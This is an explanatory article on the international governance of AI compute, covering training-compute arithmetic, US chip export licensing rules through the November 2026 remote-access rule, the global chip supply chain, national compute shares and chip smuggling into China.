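# International governance of AI compute and the legal status of AI models across borders

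## Chips, model weights and borders: the facts behind the dispute

International governance of AI compute consists of the export laws, alliances and proposed treaties through which states decide who may buy, rent or use the chips that advanced AI models need. Analysts measure compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train or run those models, by the chips available or the operations performed. A few companies in a few countries make the best chips, so a few governments can ration them. The US government has done so since October 2022, mainly against China, by requiring export licences. Researchers have also proposed treaties that would limit every signatory, including the United States.

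The models themselves raise a related problem. A developer can send a finished model to another country as a file, and lawyers must then decide how to classify it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, made certain advanced models an export item in their own right, though it has since rescinded that rule. The same file may also count as property or as data. Another question is whether the law could ever protect a model for its own sake, as it protects a refugee.

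The dispute concerns who gets compute and how the law classifies an AI model when it crosses a border. These questions are linked because a model can run only where someone supplies the chips for it.

### What a model consists of

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very large table of numbers called the model weights. The program specifies a long series of multiplications and additions that use these weights. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses these calculations to predict the next token.

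Training creates or changes the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, runs the model on a stretch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The developer repeats this process until the model has gone through trillions of tokens. Inference runs the finished model to get answers, without changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on servers they control and sell the model's answers.

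The unit of account for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total number of FLOP that go into a model's training is its training compute. A common approximation puts training at six FLOP per weight per token, and inference at two. Take an invented but realistic model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

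The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it sustains 40% of that peak, a plausible rate in a large training run, one chip would need about 2,900 years to train the model, and 16,000 chips would need about 66 days. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast links.

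Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, estimate that training a model significantly beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They argue that governments could sustain a pause on frontier training by halting production of the chips that make it possible, but they leave the decision whether to pause to policymakers. Their argument is stronger if training needs that many chips, because a secret run would be harder to hide, so the estimate should be checked. It seems reasonable, since at the same 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 290 days, or less time with newer chips.

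Copying a model is much faster than training it. At two bytes per weight, the invented model's weights fill 800 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can carry in under two hours. Running the copy takes far less compute than training did, but it still requires chips with enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten of them, and more in practice because the calculation also needs memory. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the number of chips needed, with some loss of quality. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview page by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of such chips at tens of thousands of dollars each.

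This asymmetry is a large part of why governments have targeted chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what makes compute convenient to regulate: it is detectable, since training draws a great deal of power in a physical place; excludable, since a government can keep chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, since one can count operations. Weights, by contrast, are hard to detect in transit, and nobody can recall a published copy.

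"Quantifiable" is the weakest of the three, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical model above would exceed three times that threshold. Ansari notes that the threshold is static, while the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months.

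### How the US rules score a chip

An export official has to judge a chip before anyone has trained anything on it, so the US rules rate the hardware. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the older criteria for advanced chips, which stand in entry 3A090 of the US control list, with simpler ones. They rest on a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

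TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can multiply the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers used in those operations.

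There is one trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the fastest version of the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rule goes by the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the product is the same. Where the products differ, the highest one counts. Multiplying puts chips designed for different number formats on one scale.

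According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, a company applying for a licence must add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment and state the total. For ten thousand H100s, the total is about 158 million. Researchers mostly prefer to measure total computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

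Both units leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that counts only operations can therefore underrate chips that are good at running models.

### From mirrors to data centres

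Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print with it. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Berkeley professors in Mint. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which ASML gets from a single German firm, Zeiss.

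Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD, and Google (working with Broadcom), design most AI chips. They own no factories to make them, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical components, two of which come from Taiwan. These are the finished wafers and the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one unit. The third, high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American firm Micron as a smaller supplier. *Why Taiwan Matters to the United States*, a Bangla opinion column in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo, credits Taiwan with 90% of the most advanced chips and Taiwanese firms with assembling about 90% of AI servers. The column argues for close ties between Taiwan and the United States.

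No single state controls the whole chip supply chain. The US government can give Nvidia orders directly, but it needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, or some way to pressure them. China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which makers of chips and chipmaking machines need.

China has had much less success building a chip supply chain that avoids other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its studies, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Another study in the collection finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies.

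All this matters more because chip factories have little spare capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on new data centres, since extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project that wants Europe to acquire more compute, expects the growth of the world's AI computing capacity to slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, largely because there will be too few EUV machines. It also argues that, because factories already run close to their limit, a data centre in Europe takes chips that others would have received and adds nothing to the world's total. For the next few years at least, a government that licenses a shipment is dividing up a more or less fixed supply.

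### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) uses the same data to put the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026.

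Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 18%, largely because they count different things. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weak models. According to Europe 2031, the chips of Chinese companies account for 11.5% of the world's total by electricity use. The same chips make up only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that compute equal to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by then, or roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate raises China's share from 5% to about 8%, which is not far from the 10% estimated from the customs records.

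In an older count, Epoch AI found that China had 15% of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 and the United States had about three-quarters. The United States leads under every method, but China's share is uncertain by a factor of about two.

Other countries have little AI compute. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in scientific supercomputing, play a marginal part in AI supercomputing. But in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast interview from November 2026, the former White House official Chris McGuire ranks Singapore third, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He takes this as a sign that demand from China has moved to Southeast Asia.

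The largest sites are even more unevenly distributed. Using Epoch AI's data, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that companies had opened or started more than 60 giant AI data centres by July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

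The location of a data centre does not show who uses it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models. Foreign customers can also rent chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Combined with the 10% of chips located in China, that estimate would give Chinese developers roughly a sixth of the world's compute, but this is a rough guess because the two estimates come from different methods.

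These shares can also shift quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. A country that lost access to new chips would keep its old ones, but its share of the total would fall to about a sixth of its former level within two years.

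### Whose law applies

Under an old rule, codified in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. An agreement on compute between the United States and China would therefore leave the Netherlands free to sell lithography machines and Malaysia free to host data centres, unless they joined. Each state also has authority over its own territory. It can pass laws for the chips and weights there, inspect or close a data centre, and seize what is inside, but it may not send officials to do the same in another state without that state's permission. It may, however, attach conditions to its exports. A foreign buyer who breaks them risks losing future deliveries, and this threat gives US export licences their force in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

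## How export licences decide which countries get AI chips

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan receives an order from a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for 250 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and the servers will not pass through the United States. Even so, the seller needs a US licence under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

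### One shipment, step by step

US law applies to the servers through the foreign direct product rule. US export law can cover a product made abroad if it results directly from certain American software or technology, or if the essential equipment in the factory does. The product need not contain any American parts, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* (2024) explains. The H200 easily qualifies because Nvidia's designs and many of TSMC's tools are American. BIS interprets its authority broadly. In May 2025 it warned companies that even using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips risks violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

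The law also covers transfers outside the United States. A shipment of servers from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is a "reexport". If the data centre later sells the servers to another company in Malaysia, that is an "in-country transfer", which can need its own licence.

The next step is to classify the chips and servers. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category, 3A090.a. The servers fall under 4A090, which covers computers containing such chips. A chip with a lower TPP can still fall under 3A090 because of its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its silicon area. BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by ordering more, smaller chips.

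The lawyers then look up the destination. Since 19 November 2026, Malaysia has been on the list of countries to which exports need a licence. Before then, the seller could have sent the servers to an ordinary Malaysian company without one.

The buyer's ownership can matter more than its location. If its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the seller needs a licence wherever the servers go. Group D:5 consists of the roughly 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS introduced this test in 2023 to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. If the parent is American, the licence requirement for Malaysia does not apply, provided that the exporter sends BIS monthly reports.

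The seller also has to ask who will use the chips. Section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence if the seller knows that the data centre will rent more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The seller also needs a licence if a party to the sale is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign firms it considers a security risk.

Exporters can ship some chips without an ordinary licence. In 2024 BIS split one licence exception into two, according to the Federal Register text. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers certain chips for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, while Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers less sensitive destinations. Exporters using NAC must notify BIS and wait 25 days, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), but ACA requires no notice. Neither exception helps the seller in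 Taiwan, because both cover chips that are weaker or not meant for data centres.

The seller therefore has to apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither, which it calls case-by-case review and applies to Malaysia. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances of approval thus depend partly on what the Malaysian government does.

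### From a China rule to a world rule and back

The US export controls of October 2022 targeted only China. Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022) describes how they required licences to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. They also restricted chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) quotes a speech that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave shortly before the controls to explain the reasoning behind them. He argued that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

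The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia soon made two versions of its chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, so it could keep selling to China. The October 2023 rules dropped the data-speed criterion. They also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Applicants could expect approval for exports to those countries not under an arms embargo.

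In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, faced a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, did not count towards the quota, and operators of data centres could apply for a special status that let them exceed it.
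- China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

The quotas never came into use. Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal opinion by Congress's auditor. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule.

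However, the press release did not change the text of the regulations, and it created uncertainty about the headquarters test for buyers, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section. After May 2025, companies asked BIS whether the test still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026), and BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement back to November 2023 and describes the guidance as a response to industry confusion. Some sellers had therefore been unsure for a year whether they could supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

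The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removing its tiers, quotas and control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The agency can therefore still claim authority over a Taiwanese-made chip in almost any country, even where it currently requires no licence.

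### Who needs a licence since November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later. One law firm, WilmerHale, dates the release to 15 November, but the docket number and the other firms' accounts point to the 16th. The table covers buyers with no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. It combines the review standards in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) with Asianet Newsable's report on the five new countries.

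| Destination | Licence for an H200? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for the H200 and weaker chips, presumption of denial for stronger ones |
| Other arms-embargoed countries, such as Russia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other countries on the older list, such as Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and all end users in advance | Presumption of approval |
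| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has an American parent and the exporter files monthly reports | Case by case |
| Most others, such as Germany and Japan | No | None needed |

One odd result is that a buyer in Kazakhstan, which has needed licences since 2023, starts with a presumption of approval, while a buyer in Singapore does not. BIS chose the five new countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips could reach forbidden buyers or uses. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the choice of the four Asian countries to the data centres that companies built there to serve Chinese customers.

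The exemption for American companies could matter as much as the licences themselves. Microsoft or Amazon can fill a data centre in Johor without applying to BIS for a licence, as long as its suppliers report the shipments, while a Malaysian rival must apply and wait. The rule sets no quota for Malaysia, but it gives American cloud companies an advantage there, and the country could end up hosting a large amount of compute that is mostly foreign-owned.

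Most shipments to the UAE still need a licence, but applicants can expect to get one, and recipients on the pre-approved list need none. The UAE was already on the 2023 list. In July 2026 BIS changed its country groups in the UAE's favour, which is apparently why the November rule names the country separately. Law firms' descriptions of the UAE's position seem to conflict, mostly because they use different starting points. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) counts the UAE among the countries with a new licence requirement, whereas Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) presents the rule as preserving favourable treatment.

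Governments that do not cooperate risk slow licences. BIS also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with measures including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. This pressure seems to have had some effect already. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

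### Why the rule affects chip designers in Israel

Licensing exports of finished chips achieves little if a Chinese company can design its own chip and order it from TSMC through a shell company abroad. Something like this may have happened. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip made for it was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

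In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Because a chip factory often cannot tell what a customer will do with a chip, the rule requires the factory to presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip, unless specified evidence rebuts the presumption. The simplest evidence is the designer's status. BIS vets "approved" designers by name, while "authorized" designers qualify by meeting general conditions, including where they have their headquarters. In April 2026, BIS gave designers until the end of that year to apply for approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Applicants may count as authorized for 180 days.

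Under the November 2026 rule, designers from the countries that need chip licences can no longer rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a low transistor count, so they need one of the two statuses. Factories and packaging companies also need a licence to ship AI chips for any designer who has neither status, wherever the chips go. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries cannot become authorized, and that Israel is outside both groups. An Israeli company can import H200s without a licence, but TSMC needs one to ship AI chips designed by an Israeli start-up unless BIS has already approved the start-up.

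The rule affects much more than AI, because phones, televisions and cars also use 16-nanometre chips. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments for Chinese and other chip designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* expects trouble for Samsung's contract chipmaking and for packaging companies, which had relied on a fast track that the rule has largely closed.

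### What China may buy

China can again buy some advanced American chips. Until January 2026, applications to export the H200 there faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States.

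The conditions are unusual for an export licence. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States before going to China. The Chinese recipient must show how it secures the chips and screens customers who might use them remotely. BIS also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. In a hypothetical case where Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau. That is almost half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chip smuggling into China by the end of 2025.

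When President Trump announced the H200 sales to China in December 2025, he said the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The B200, a leading Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's. Applications to sell it to China still face a presumption of denial.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips in several ways, only some of which clearly break the law. Smugglers bring chips into China without a licence. Companies may also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, which the 2023 headquarters test forbids, or rent them in a foreign data centre, which many lawyers considered legal until November 2026. Rising chip imports in Malaysia are poor evidence of smuggling because chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese tenants also count as imports.

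Court cases are firmer evidence but cover much less smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. Nearly all of that estimate rests on inference, though it may still be right because prosecutors catch only some smugglers.

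The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. TechCrunch also reported that the US government had wanted to put the company on a special entity list.

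Huang has resigned, but the other claims are still allegations. The Vanguard USA's account mentions no finding by a court or by BIS that Megaspeed diverted chips or that anyone there spied for China. It is also unclear what a diversion charge would cover. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them over a network, the case depends on whether the older rules already prohibited this, as BIS now maintains.

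### Whether the controls slow China down

Supporters of the controls can point to China's roughly sevenfold deficit in AI compute and to Huawei's small output. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If these were all Ascend 910Cs, each about 80% as fast as an H100, they would equal about 160,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled stock is four times as large. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, since it suggests that his agency's controls work. But smuggling on anything like this scale would make little sense if Chinese companies could get equally good chips at home.

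These numbers do not show how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies were already spending more on data centres than Chinese ones before October 2022, and they would probably lead today even without the controls. Smuggling and renting abroad also reduce the controls' effect. If Epoch AI's figures are right, smuggled chips make up more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies own. These companies also rent a good deal more compute abroad.

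Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, but Chinese companies did turn to domestic suppliers. The Chinese state has also spent more. The third round of its national chip fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the government had already set a goal in 2014 of leading every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, so the controls may have sped up this effort but did not start it.

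Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Refusing to sell China finished chips creates demand for Huawei's, while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. Each H200 that Nvidia sells to China takes a sale from Huawei and weakens China's chip industry if Chinese factories can make more chips than they can sell. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the H200s add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales.

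The evidence favours the second view for now. Huawei depends on foreign memory chips, and more customers would not solve that supply problem. On that view, refusing to sell Blackwell chips slows China, and the H200 licences give away some of the advantage. The argument would change if China learned to make its own memory and advanced lithography machines in quantity. Its chipmakers could then use the home market the controls had left to them, and American companies would have lost sales and the influence that came with them.

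## Controls on renting compute across borders

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them. It can rent H200s in Johor, upload its program and training text over the internet, and download the finished weights, while the chips stay in a Malaysian operator's racks. US export law applied when someone exported, reexported or transferred a listed item, and the Chinese company received no such item. The headquarters test did not cover the arrangement either, because the buyer of the chips was Malaysian.

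BIS had confirmed in earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that selling computing capacity falls outside the regulations because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A&O Shearman explain that Chinese companies could therefore rent advanced chips in third countries even though they could not import them.

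In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, however, BIS claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Section 744.23, an older provision, requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this always included chips shipped on such a company's behalf, for example if the company paid for them or used more than half of the data centre's compute. BIS tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deployments contestable, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that renting to companies like Alibaba and ByteDance was not illegal until 16 November. The old advice is strictly compatible with the new claim, because it concerned the rental service rather than the earlier shipment of the chips. But an operator who relied on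 that advice and built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant could fairly complain.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh (2026) reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute's total combines chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are rented in 2026, which is 22%, so "a quarter" is rounded up. The forecast for 2027 is 2.8 million out of 8.8 million.

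Some of these inputs are very uncertain. If the institute's figure for smuggled chips were off by up to 600,000 H100-equivalents in either direction, the rented share could be anywhere from 19% to 25%. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is wider than that.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) uses a new model of Chinese compute and estimates a similar share, roughly a fifth, which is much lower than ChinaTalk's earlier estimates. If a fifth is right, Chinese developers use about an eighth of the world's compute, rather than the sixth implied by the older figure of two-fifths.

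The average understates how much rented chips matter for the best Chinese models. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It calls these numbers illustrative. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from the latest DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group models that the companies had developed them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody may currently export to China. If he is right, the companies either rented the chips or used smuggled ones, but his analysis does not show which.

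According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at a site that Oracle uses on the Indonesian island of Batam.

### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 came into force on 19 November 2026. Anyone who ships advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review (2026) notes that the usual licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS specifies otherwise.

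The threshold adds up the chips' scores, so for the H100 or H200 it works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Press reports often round this to 750. With newer chips the number is lower, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* (2026) puts it at about 330. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

The data centre in Johor that ordered 250 servers with eight H200s each has 2,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, so it can rent out 38% of them to Chinese companies before it reaches the threshold. BIS appears to count all such customers together, so renting 400 chips to Alibaba and 400 to Tencent would exceed the threshold. Once the data centre is over the threshold, a supplier who knows this needs a licence for any further advanced chips it sends there, even if they are for a Malaysian bank.

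Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by using several buildings. BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network connection lets them share work and data as a single pool. An operator that rents a Chinese company 500 H200s in Johor and another 500 on Batam exceeds the threshold only if the two sites are linked.

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. Developers rarely publish how many chips they used to train their newest models, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000. Each of those chips was about a third as fast as an H100, but together they had around ten times the computing power that the threshold allows. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s most of a year, and would take the 760 H100s allowed under the threshold more than a century.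 In one year, at 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The threshold also covers a lot of renting that has nothing to do with frontier training. The hypothetical model with 400 billion weights needs at least ten H100s per copy, so 760 chips could run at most 76 copies, and a popular chatbot might need more. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have exempted shipments more than twice that size from licensing as small orders.

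#### Whose compute counts

The headquarters test applies to renters as it does to buyers, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks BIS's guidance requires companies to look at who controls a customer as well as who owns it.

The threshold also covers intermediaries because it applies to compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and BIS again interprets "for" broadly. If a Thai start-up rents 1,000 H200s to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, an exporter who has reason to know of the arrangement needs a licence, even though the data centre has no Chinese customer. The same applies if the start-up merely supplies the Chinese company with AI models.

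#### Knowledge and customer checks

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the data centre's customers when it ships the chips. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask. It must find out from the data centre how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, according to Holland & Knight and WilmerHale. National Law Review describes a missing answer more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

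Both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Under the version discussed there, providers would verify who uses their chips and report it to the US government. Section 744.24 instead relies on the supplier, who collects the data centre's answers and must be able to show them to BIS. Suppliers have good reason to keep careful records, but much less reason to ask questions that could lose them a customer.

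#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides the compute only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports this to BIS. Such a system chooses which videos, products or posts to show a user. BIS requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, which rules out anything that generates new text or images.

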